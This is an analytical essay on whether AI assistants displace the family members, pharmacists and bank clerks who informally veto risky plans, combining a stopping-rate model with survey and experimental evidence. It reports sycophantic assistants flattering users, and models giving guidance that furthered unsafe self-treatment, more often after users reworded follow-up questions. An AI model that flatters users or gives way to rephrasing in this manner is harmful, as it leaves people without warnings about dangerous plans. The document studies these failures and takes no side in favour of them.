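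A hold can last up to 25 business days at first, and up to 55 if the firm has reported the matter to a state authority or a court. State agencies can also ask for more time. Firms don't have to use holds. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a maximum of 145 business days, and a separate delay of up to 10 business days for customers of any age whom a firm believes to be the target of fraud.

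A hold keeps the money in the account while the firm talks to the customer out of the fraudster's hearing. The firm can also ring a daughter or a friend who might otherwise never have known about the plan, which gives an informal veto a second chance to work. But the customer must have named a contact, and in a 2024 survey reported in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), only 42% of investors said they had. Of those who had not, 81% could not remember being asked and 49% were willing to name someone. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, reports that some firms have also failed to explain in writing when they might call the contact. These figures show how widely the arrangement is in place, but not how many bad transfers it has stopped.

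FINRA acknowledges that holds may also cause customers to miss investment opportunities, resent the intrusion or move their money elsewhere, and that it cannot estimate how large these effects are.

The British and American schemes protect people from being cheated, but not from bad plans. A broker who thinks a 70-year-old is foolish to put her savings into her nephew's restaurant has no grounds for a hold unless the nephew seems to be exploiting her. Her sister could object simply because the restaurant is likely to fail. The schemes matter most for plans that rest on deception, such as investment scams, which cost British victims a record £221.5 million in 2025.

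### How an assistant could weaken the check

An AI assistant cannot hand over medicine or cash, so a user who has to go to the counter still meets someone who can refuse. That check weakens only if the user buys online, arrives with prepared answers, or no longer asks the pharmacist questions they would once have asked. The German, Danish and Finnish studies predate ChatGPT, and the French one recorded what customers requested but not whom they had consulted, so these studies give only indirect evidence of how much each change would matter.

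Customers can move away from a gatekeeper without any help from AI, as British payment figures show. In 2020, branches handled 8,968 of the 244,571 payments that victims made to scammers, or 3.7%. By 2025 they handled 5,289 of 519,433, or 1%, while 79% went through mobile banking apps. Clerks trained under the Banking Protocol therefore never see most of the payments they might have questioned. But apps can also carry warnings. Cases in which criminals posed as the police or bank staff fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, and UK Finance thinks publicity campaigns and warnings during the payment process probably caused the fall. Romance and investment scams reached record numbers over the same period, so the warnings have not worked equally well against every kind of scam.

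Sweden provides a rough test of what happens when customers can buy medicine without going to a pharmacy. It allowed other shops to sell paracetamol from 2009, and poisonings rose by 40% by 2013, according to *Pediatric pharmaceutical interventions in self-medication* (Bedhomme, Vaillant-Roussel and colleagues, 2023). In 2015 the authorities restricted the tablets to pharmacies again. This comparison cannot separate the loss of the pharmacist's questions from the convenience of buying tablets with the groceries, and some overdoses are deliberate. Given how little the staff in Gothenburg asked, easier access seems the more likely cause.

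Neither example shows that assistants lead people to buy online when they would otherwise have gone to a counter. It can happen in a single case. A man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT had ordered the chemical online. But an assistant could also tell a user to speak to a pharmacist before ordering.

**Preparing answers.** Pharmacists depend heavily on what customers tell them. Conversation helped uncover the problem in 95.2% of the French interventions, the customer's medication history in 12.7%, and the shared dispensing record in 3.2%. A man who has asked an assistant what the pharmacist will want to know could therefore get his hawthorn by saying he takes nothing else.

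He could also have worked that out for himself. Ylä-Rautio and colleagues found only four cases of intentional misuse among the 339 problems they recorded, but they suspect the true number is higher because most people who misuse medicines try to hide it. An assistant would most help customers who do not know which answer will cause trouble. Prepared answers would be less useful if pharmacists had records, since a pharmacist with a list of the man's prescriptions would see at once that his answers were false. German pharmacists who had a customer's drug history found significantly more wrong doses and drug interactions than those who did not.

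A customer who used to ask the pharmacist whether hawthorn is safe to take with his tablets may now ask an AI assistant and go to the pharmacy only to buy it. The pharmacist can still refuse the sale, but she no longer hears the question that would have alerted her to a reason to refuse.

In the German study, more than three-quarters of customers asked for a specific product, and these customers had about 80% of the problems. Customers who had already made up their minds were thus at least as likely to have a problem as those who came in with a symptom. Eickhoff and colleagues recommend paying special attention to customers who request a product, because they often do not ask for advice. The pharmacists found the problems anyway, which suggests that customers who don't ask for advice come to limited harm if staff question them unprompted.

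One reason the Danish technicians did not counsel a customer was that he already knew the product. Someone who has spent half an hour discussing hawthorn with an AI assistant may well sound as if he does, and staff could then skip the question about his other medicines. The conversation could also have the opposite effect, if the assistant mentions a possible interaction and the customer asks the pharmacist about it.

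## What changes when several advisers become one

Suppose the stopping rate is 0.20 for the wife of the man with the blood pressure tablets, 0.15 for his brother and 0.25 for the pharmacist. These rates and the example's other inputs are invented, because nobody has measured how often real advisers stop one-off plans.

A bad plan has a probability of 0.80 of getting past his wife, 0.85 of getting past his brother and 0.75 of getting past the pharmacist. Suppose the three act independently, so that a plan his wife lets through is no more likely than any other to get past his brother. The chance that a bad plan gets past all three is then 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.51, so together they stop about half of his bad plans, although none of them alone stops more than a quarter.

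Suppose the man also has a candid assistant with a stopping rate of 0.40, much higher than that of any of the three people. If he consults only the assistant, 0.60 of his bad plans go ahead, compared with 0.51 when he tells only the three people. If he consults the assistant and still tells all three, the share falls to 0.60 × 0.51 = 0.31. A test that compared the assistant with a typical friend would miss the harm of replacing all three people with it, because it would count the loss of only one adviser.

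### The break-even displaced share

Most users probably fall somewhere between telling everyone and telling no one. Let d be the displaced share, s the assistant's stopping rate and aᵢ the stopping rate of each person. If a share d of his conversations with his wife no longer happen, her stopping rate falls from 0.20 to (1 − d) × 0.20, and the other two fall in the same way. The chance that a bad plan survives is then

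(1 − s) × Π(1 − (1 − d)aᵢ)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for the three people. The man is exactly as safe as before when this equals 0.51. For the candid assistant, s is 0.40, so the people can let through 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85 of bad plans before he is worse off. They reach that point when d is about 74%. For a sycophantic assistant that stops only 0.10 of bad plans, the people can let through just 0.57, and the break-even displaced share is about 14%.

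| Displaced share | Bad plans that go ahead, candid assistant | Bad plans that go ahead, sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 46% |
| 25% | 37% | 55% |
| 50% | 44% | 66% |
| 75% | 51% | 77% |
| 100% | 60% | 90% |

The harm depends on both how many conversations with other people an assistant displaces and how often it stops a bad plan. Even a sycophantic assistant lowers the number of bad plans if its users keep talking to their families, and a candid one can replace half of those conversations and still leave users safer than before. An assistant that displaced half of the conversations would need a stopping rate of 0.30 to break even, and one that displaced them all would need 0.49. Assessing the harm therefore requires combining evidence about how often people ask assistants instead of each other with evidence about how often assistants object.

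The formula assumes that conversations disappear one at a time, so a man who no longer tells his wife may still tell his brother. If he instead tells either all three people or none of them, the break-even share falls only slightly, to 69% for the candid assistant and 12% for the sycophantic one.

### When people miss the same plans

Independence matters more. The same three people could do much better or much worse than the assistant, depending on how often they stop the same plans. If his wife and brother stop only plans that the pharmacist would also stop, 0.75 of bad plans survive, and the candid assistant does better on its own. If no two of the three ever stop the same plan, their stopping rates add up to 0.60, and only 0.40 of bad plans survive.

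For two advisers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. They use it for two AI models that both accept the same false claim, but it works for any pair. If the advisers miss a bad plan with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

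If his wife and the pharmacist miss bad plans independently of each other, 60% of bad plans get past both of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 65%. It can't exceed 75%, because the pharmacist catches the other 25%.

Real advisers probably have some of the same blind spots and some different ones. A wife sees what her husband eats and a pharmacist knows which drugs interact, so they should catch different mistakes. But a wife and a brother may share a family belief that herbs are harmless.

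Secrecy also makes people fail together, because none of them can object to a plan that the man keeps to himself. Suppose he hides half of his bad plans from everyone and tells all three people about the rest. To keep the same average stopping rates, they must stop the plans they hear about twice as often, at rates of 40%, 30% and 50%. Together they then stop 79% of those plans and none of the hidden ones, so about 60% of all his bad plans go ahead. The candid assistant alone would do at least as well if he told it everything. Telling an assistant about plans he would otherwise hide can therefore make up for much of the protection he loses when he stops consulting people.

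### One objection or one approval

The man's advisers resemble a structure that economists have studied in organisations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared "hierarchies", where a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, with "polyarchies", where one approval is enough. Hierarchies let through fewer bad projects but reject more good ones.

The wife, the brother and the pharmacist form a hierarchy as long as the man drops a plan whenever any one of them objects. If he instead went ahead whenever at least one of them let the plan pass, all three would have to object to stop him. The probability that all three would object to a bad plan is 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.25, or less than 1%, so more than 99% of his bad plans would go ahead.

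An assistant can push him from one structure towards the other without displacing any conversations. Suppose he still tells all three people, but overrules them whenever the assistant lets the plan through. A plan then fails only if the assistant and at least one person would both have stopped it. The share of bad plans that go ahead rises from 0.51 to 0.80 with the candid assistant and to 0.95 with the sycophantic one, even though the displaced share is zero. The break-even calculation therefore assumes that an assistant's approval does not weaken anyone else's objection.

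### Rewording the question

A user can also create a polyarchy with a single assistant, by rewording the question until the assistant approves, since one approval is enough. If each wording of a bad plan independently has a 0.3 chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

The tries are not really independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject items in four kinds of test, such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they repeated a question to the same model, the underlying correlation between its errors had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. At a correlation of 1.00, five tries leave the chance of approval at 0.30, the same as one try. At 0.84, five tries raise it to about 0.47.

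Rewording a question can change a model's answer more often than repeating it does, depending on what the user changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and varied how each story was told. Small edits, such as removing a sentence, changed the verdict on who was to blame in 7.5% of cases. That is hardly more than chance, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same story again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

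These changes went in both directions, so a user looking for approval could get disapproval instead. Adding a line in which the narrator denied wrongdoing made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. Verdicts also changed most often in ambiguous cases. A man who rewords a plainly reckless plan may therefore have less success than the 0.83 suggests.

Follow-up questions seem to be a more effective way to get round an objection. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations each. In each conversation, a user with a serious illness announced a plan to treat it without a doctor. The models' first answers gave guidance that helped the plan along in 26.4% of conversations. After two follow-ups that asked for similar information in a different way, the share of conversations with at least one such answer rose to 71.6%.

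The follow-ups did more than give the user extra chances to get unsafe guidance. Three independent tries at the first-answer rate would have produced it in 60% of conversations, which is below the actual figure. Each follow-up was more likely than the first question to draw unsafe guidance, at 63.0% and 53.1%. If the three answers had been independent of one another, 87% of conversations would have contained unsafe guidance. The actual figure was lower because some conversations stayed safe throughout while others failed repeatedly. The models differed greatly. Of the conversations each model began safely, Grok 4.3 later failed in 24.4%, the lowest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 96.2%, the highest.

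Helping with a plan is not quite the same as approving of it, and a user may drop a plan after the first warning without asking again. But the experiment used fixed follow-ups, and a determined user could adapt theirs to the model's replies.

### Asking several assistants

Someone who has stopped asking people might try to replace them with several assistants. If three candid assistants each let through 60% of bad plans, together they would let through only 22% (0.60³), provided they were independent and the user gave way to any objection. That is a much smaller share than the wife, the brother and the pharmacist would let through.

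But different models tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), Sah and Stiglitz assumed that screeners' errors are independent. Li and Hai dropped this assumption and showed that a hierarchy protects less as its members share more errors, and that a group whose errors coincide completely is no better than one member. They measured an average error correlation of about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families. At that level, the three candid assistants would let through about 38% of bad plans. This is still much better than asking one assistant, but the improvement is only a little over half of what independent errors would have provided.

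*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies, so better models do not necessarily give more varied advice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered legal questions incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

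*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families could tell if one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. A user who hears the same answer from three assistants may therefore feel surer than the evidence warrants. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) also describes this danger.

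A single objection may be enough to veto a decision, so how often every adviser fails at once matters more than how the majority votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including some of the best available in mid-2026, all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a group of three or more fails together.

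Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether different models make the same mistakes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes a question that all 34 models answered wrongly, 33 of them in a way that could have seriously harmed a patient. But in *LiveMedBench* (2026), the 100 cases on which each model scored worst overlapped little from one model to the next. Both findings can be true, because models can have mostly different weaknesses and still share a few dangerous ones.

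People seem to add more variety. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five older models with physicians on 2,133 written cases. When a model's list of five diagnoses left out the correct one, individual physicians named it 30% to 38% of the time. Adding a physician to a model improved the diagnoses, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. This is consistent with a weaker adviser helping by catching what the stronger one misses. A brother knows less medicine than these physicians, so he would catch fewer medical errors, but he may know other important things about the man.

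Shared errors also change how harm is distributed across users. If a million people ask their wives about hawthorn, some wives will object and some won't. If they all ask one assistant that is wrong about hawthorn, nearly all of them may get the same bad advice. The average survival rate could be the same in both cases, but a single mistake by the assistant would affect far more people, and correcting it would help far more. Uniform advice is dangerous mainly where the assistant is wrong. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), AI advice made people's choices more alike but also more accurate where there was a right answer, even though the model's language was sycophantic.

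### Good plans that people stop

The calculation so far covers only bad plans, so an adviser who objected to everything would look perfect. Suppose the wife also stops 8% of the man's good plans, the brother 5% and the pharmacist 10%. Together they let through 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.79 of his good plans and block 21%, while the assistant blocks 5%. If a fifth of all plans are bad, 1,000 plans from men like him would turn out as follows.

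| Who checks the plans | Bad plans that go ahead (of 200) | Good plans stopped (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| The three people | 102 | 171 |
| Candid assistant alone | 120 | 40 |
| Sycophantic assistant alone | 180 | 40 |
| The three people and the candid assistant | 61 | 202 |

Replacing the people with the candid assistant lets 18 more bad plans and 131 more good ones go ahead. The people are the better filter only if a bad plan does more than about 7 times as much harm as a good plan does good. That might well be true of a fast that could end in a stroke, but it probably isn't true of taking up cold-water swimming or spending too much on a guitar. For plans like those, the man may be better off without his family's opinion.

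The threshold is sensitive to the other inputs. The people do better than the sycophantic assistant even if the harm from a bad plan is only 1.7 times the benefit of a good one. If half of all plans were bad, the threshold for the candid assistant would fall from 7 to 1.8. People may well bring their riskiest ideas to others, in which case more than a fifth of the plans would be bad.

Many informal vetoes also delay a good plan without ending it. If the man's wife makes him wait a week to see his doctor and he then goes ahead, he has lost only a week. If the average blocked good plan lost only a quarter of its value, the threshold would again be about 1.8. But some bad plans also resume after a delay, which would raise the threshold again.

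Adding the candid assistant to the three people is easier to justify than replacing them with it. Adding it stops another 41 bad plans but also another 31 good ones, so it is worthwhile unless the harm from a bad plan is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a good one.

Further advisers bring diminishing returns. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz examined how many screeners an organisation should have, given that each extra evaluation has a cost and that stricter screening rejects more good projects. If the man's wife is the first to hear of the 1,000 plans, she stops 40 bad ones and 64 good ones. A fourth adviser with the same rates, hearing only the plans that the other three people had let through, would stop 20 bad ones and 50 good ones. Telling the fourth adviser would be worthwhile only if a bad plan loses at least 2.5 times or so what a good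 one gains, compared with 1.6 times for the wife, before counting the time and arguments involved.

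## Whether people ask assistants instead of other people

The break-even calculation requires a displaced share, which nobody has measured for wives, brothers or friends. Researchers more often publish the share of people who ask assistants for advice, which can't be used in its place.

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about a risky plan. Before assistants existed, some would have told a partner or friend, and the rest would have told nobody.

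| | Tell someone as well (addition) | No longer tell anyone (displacement) | Would have told nobody (new disclosure) | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Second town | 15 | 45 | 40 | 75% |
| Third town | 15 | 0 | 85 | 0% |

A pollster would count 100 users in each town. If she also asked whether they had told anyone else, she could distinguish the first town from the others, but not the second from the third, because in both 15 people had told someone and 85 had not. Yet the assistant has replaced 45 conversations with family and friends in the second town and none in the third, where 85 people have had a reply to plans they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

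To tell these two towns apart, the pollster has to know what people would have done without the assistant. She can ask users to guess, or she can randomly assign some people to use an assistant and others to go without.

### How many people ask

The health policy organisation KFF (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup each polled American adults about using AI for health. Raynes and Maese reported Gallup's results in April 2026 in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked younger Americans about mental health in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Ipsos bva's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens*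 (2026) covers young people in France, Germany, Ireland and Sweden.

| Survey | When | Who answered | How many use AI this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | 27 October to 22 December 2025 | 5,660 US adults | 25% have asked AI about health |
| McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | 19.2% have asked a chatbot for mental health advice |
| Ipsos bva | 9 to 26 January 2026 | 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 | Nearly half have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot |
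| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | 32% asked AI about health in the past year |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 18 to 22 May 2026 | 1,000 US adults who use AI for these purposes | They make up 27% of adult internet users |
| Pew Research Center | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | 51% use chatbots, and half of those ask about symptoms |

The habit is clearly common. Most of these surveys concern health, where the person replaced may be a doctor, a friend or nobody.

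### Visits that people skipped

Gallup came closest to measuring displacement, though only for doctors and other healthcare providers. It asked people whether, in the past 30 days, information from AI had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen." Of those who had recently asked AI about health, 14% said yes. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the question's wording and its sample size of 2,407.

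That figure is a share of people, whereas the displaced share is a share of conversations, and many people have no reason to see a doctor in a given month. If 100 recent users would otherwise have made 50 visits, and 14 of them skipped one each, the displaced share would be 28%. If they would have made 100 visits, it would be 14%. Both are far below the 74% at which the man with the blood pressure tablets broke even with a candid assistant, but neither is below the 14% at which he broke even with a sycophantic one.

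The answers are also guesses about what people would have done without the AI. Someone who felt better after two days may believe that the AI kept him from seeing a doctor when he would never have booked a visit anyway. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary, and the question did not cover visits that people made because an AI urged them to. In the same poll, 22% of those who had used AI for health said it helped them identify problems earlier, and 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a provider.

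West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), a press release from Gallup's partner in the poll, adds that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". If these are the people who answered no to the question about skipped visits, the release overstates how many saw a provider, because people with no reason to see a doctor would also have answered no. The release also projects the 14% to roughly 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with its estimate that 66 million have ever asked AI about health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

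KFF asked people what they did after consulting AI. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Some press reports have mixed up these figures, an easy mistake because 42% is also the share of physical health users who did not follow up.

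Neither figure measures displacement. People who did not follow up may have asked about a mild cold, or may have already seen the doctor and wanted help with the results. More than a quarter of KFF's users said a major reason they asked AI was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. In Gallup's poll, 56% of recent users had turned to AI because they liked to do their own research after seeing a doctor, and 59% because they liked to do it before. Both groups were using AI in addition to a doctor, at least when the appointment went ahead.

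Other users had no doctor for AI to replace. Based on KFF's percentages, about 58% of users under 30 did not see a doctor after asking about their physical health, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Poor access to care may explain some of this difference, since 38% of users under 30 said that a major reason for asking AI was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Young people may also be readier to accept an assistant's answer. Similarly, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. A chatbot does not replace a therapist for someone who could not have seen one, though it may replace a friend.

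An assistant's advice can also affect how often it replaces a conversation with another person. Sixteen percent of all adults told KFF that in the past year they had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. If a man describes his swollen ankles to an assistant, it may prompt him to talk to a doctor by telling him to book an appointment, or it may keep him from doing so by reassuring him. His wife could also do either, but she would still know about the swelling the next week and could ask about it again.

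### Keeping the chatbot secret

McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not told anyone they had done so. This figure measures whether they told anyone about using a chatbot, not whether they talked to anyone about their problems. A 17-year-old could tell her mother about her exam nerves without mentioning that she had also asked ChatGPT.

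The study even contains a sign that young people use chatbots in addition to talking to other people. Those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for it, after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex. Distressed people are probably more likely to do both, so the result doesn't show that seeing a doctor leads to chatbot use or the reverse. It also doesn't rule out displacement, since a girl who saw her doctor once might have gone three times without a chatbot.

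By November 2025, 19.2% of young people had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, about as many as had received counselling from a professional (19.8%). The chatbot figure was 13.1% a year earlier, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release on the study from the research organisation RAND. The question was broad enough to include a bad day at school. The figures don't show how many of the new users would otherwise have gone to a counsellor or a parent, so they are compatible with all three towns.

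Keeping chatbot use secret can weaken an informal veto. For example, a mother cannot correct a chatbot's advice if she does not know her daughter received it.

### Things nobody else would have heard

Many people use AI because it is private. In KFF's poll, 36% of those who had asked AI about their health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. In Pew's poll, 35% of chatbot users had used one for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Gallup used blunter wording, and 18% of recent users said they had asked AI because they were "too embarrassed to talk to a person".

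Some of this must be new disclosure, but people often talk about things that embarrass them when they have no alternative. A man who hates discussing his bowels may still have asked the pharmacist because he needed a remedy. Once he can ask an assistant, that conversation is among the first he will drop. Answers about discomfort therefore include both people who would have stayed silent and people who would have spoken up reluctantly, and these two groups have opposite implications for the argument.

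The Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey comes closer to separating them. In it, 39% of the 1,000 people surveyed said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. Taken literally, that is new disclosure. But each person may have made only one such disclosure among hundreds of ordinary conversations, and many of the examples people gave, such as their sexuality or things they were ashamed of, did not involve a plan that anyone could have stopped.

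Their written comments also describe turning to a chatbot instead of other people. One user could cry to a chatbot "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family". Another had told it how severe their mental illness was, but had kept this from their family, who would worry, and from their therapist, who might insist on inpatient treatment. This person might have stayed silent anyway, in which case the chatbot is the only adviser they told. But they might also have told the therapist once the secret became unbearable, and the chatbot may have relieved just enough pressure to prevent that. The comment doesn't show which is true, and even the person who wrote it may not know.

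People who confide in AI may also have had fewer people to talk to in the first place. In France, the research centre CRÉDOC found that 40% of those who use AI for relational purposes feel lonely always or often, compared with 18% of the rest of the population. Use was also more common among people with more complaints such as insomnia and nervousness, at 17% of those with four or five of the listed complaints and 6% of those with none. Heavy use might itself make people lonelier, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot rule that out. But if most of these users were already lonely, usage figures will overstate how often assistants replaced conversations with a spouse or sibling. Still, when a lonely person consults AI instead of their only confidant, the loss may matter a great deal because nobody else is there to object to a risky decision.

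### Whom people would rather talk to

In a four-country European survey, more young people said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with friends (68%) or parents (61%) than with a chatbot (51%). Fewer said it was easy with health professionals (49%) or psychologists (37%). France's privacy regulator and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned the survey, and Barbier and Marchandon reported the results for Reuters.

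If people tend to discuss their worries wherever talking is easiest, assistants should displace professionals before they displace friends. The skipped visits in Gallup's poll fit this pattern. Young people would also still turn to their peers, and in Gardner and Steinberg's driving game, peers made young players take more risks.

However, averages can hide a lot of displacement. Of the young people surveyed, 39% did not describe talking to their parents as easy, so up to 39% might have found it easy to talk to a chatbot but not to their parents. The survey also covered only people aged 11 to 25, so its results may not apply to a 45-year-old who has been married for twenty years.

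Even people who use AI for emotional or personal purposes mostly prefer talking with other people. In the American survey, 59% preferred talking with friends or family, 11% preferred talking with AI, and 27% valued both similarly. Only 6% said their chatbot sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people, so active discouragement can't explain much displacement. But someone who generally prefers talking with family can still turn to an assistant with a plan the family would hate.

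### Five studies of sycophantic AI

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether using an assistant changes how people approach those close to them, which surveys cannot show. The team, from Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, registered its plans in advance and ran five studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026.

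The researchers built several versions of an assistant from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second step removed any affirming language left in its replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging version that questioned users' reasoning.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what they would want from a conversation about it with either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted much more emotional support and recognition of their strengths from the person, but the ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. This suggests that a husband who wants to know whether hawthorn is safe may turn to an assistant about as readily as to his wife, but would be more likely to turn to her for sympathy.

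Sycophancy narrows that second gap. When 391 people each discussed a situation with one of the two versions, those who had the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, which is what people had mainly wanted from those close to them. They did not rate it significantly more informative.

The third study dealt most directly with displacement. Each of 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, discussed their situation with an assistant, and then answered questions about how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version felt more strongly than those who had talked to the neutral one that they had already talked the matter through enough. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, so a random person from the sycophantic group would score higher than one from the neutral group about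 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. They also expected to need more effort to be understood, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both effects were stronger when the chosen confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner, so friends and relatives may be easier to displace than partners.

These are small effects on expectations, and the researchers did not check whether people later had the conversation. Someone who feels they have talked enough may still mention the matter at dinner because their partner asks how the day went.

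#### Three weeks of conversations

In the fourth, longer study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, or to a control group without an AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The topics are relevant to the question of bad plans because the researchers designed them around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

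Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. People still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.33 standard deviations) smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and persisted for the three weeks. It seemed to depend on how well people felt the assistant understood them, not on whether the assistant made them more certain.

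The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 points out of 7, compared with 5.70), but it did not spend significantly less time with other people. The estimated difference in time was −0.05 standard deviations, and with roughly 340 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small change in either direction.

Time spent together is a poor measure of informal vetoes. The man with the tablets could eat with his wife on all 21 evenings and never mention the fast. Telling her would take ten minutes, too little to change his answer to a question about social time. The result counts against the idea that three weeks of flattery makes people withdraw from others, but it doesn't show whether they tell others less.

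The control group answered only the first and last surveys, but the researchers measured social time, satisfaction and the preference for human advisers during the weeks between. For these outcomes, they can compare the kinds of AI only with each other, not with using no AI. If the sycophantic and neutral versions had both led people to spend an hour less with their friends each week, the difference between them would still have been zero.

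The control group does allow a comparison on outcomes measured at the start and end: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above others. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on these either. The researchers also report that sycophantic AI did not increase humility or people's connection to their real relationships, whereas support from people often does.

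Most commercial assistants probably fall between the two versions. The researchers removed even ordinary encouragement from the neutral one, so the contrast may exaggerate how much a typical assistant shifts people's preferences. But the study may understate the effect in other ways. Its assistants forgot every conversation once it ended, while a commercial assistant that remembers earlier conversations takes less effort to talk to. Three weeks is also short compared with how long many people have used an assistant. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social networks, which makes them harder to dismiss as a problem only for isolated people.

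In the last study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most want to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

The break-even calculation treated the assistant's stopping rate and the displaced share as separate numbers, but they may be related. If sycophancy makes people feel they have talked enough, the assistants that object least may also displace the most conversations with other people. Users who choose a flattering assistant would then lose more human vetoes and get fewer objections from the assistant.

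### Comfort with human advisers

A second experiment found a shift in attitudes after five days. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationship topics with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to an assistant that remembered nothing, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

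By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking all three kinds of people had fallen in the groups whose assistant remembered nothing or remembered earlier chats. In the group whose assistant used a questionnaire, comfort with asking friends or experts had not fallen. However, this group was significantly more comfortable than the no-memory group only with asking experts, and the difference for friends fell just short of significance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that relies on a form seems more like a machine and is therefore harder to mistake for a human adviser, but this is a guess.

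This experiment had no comparison group without AI. Five days of thinking about boundaries and strained relationships might make anyone warier of asking friends for advice, even if they did that thinking in a notebook. The experiment also measured how comfortable participants felt, not what they did, so they may have gone on confiding in their friends as before.

Other results suggest that a friendlier assistant does not necessarily make people lonelier. Akbulut and colleagues describe a longer randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues from 2025, in which some chatbots could draw on earlier conversations. People came to see those chatbots more as friends than as tools, but the feature had no effect on their social and emotional health. However, a man might feel well even if he no longer has to defend his plans to his brother, so the health result does not show whether people consulted others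 less.

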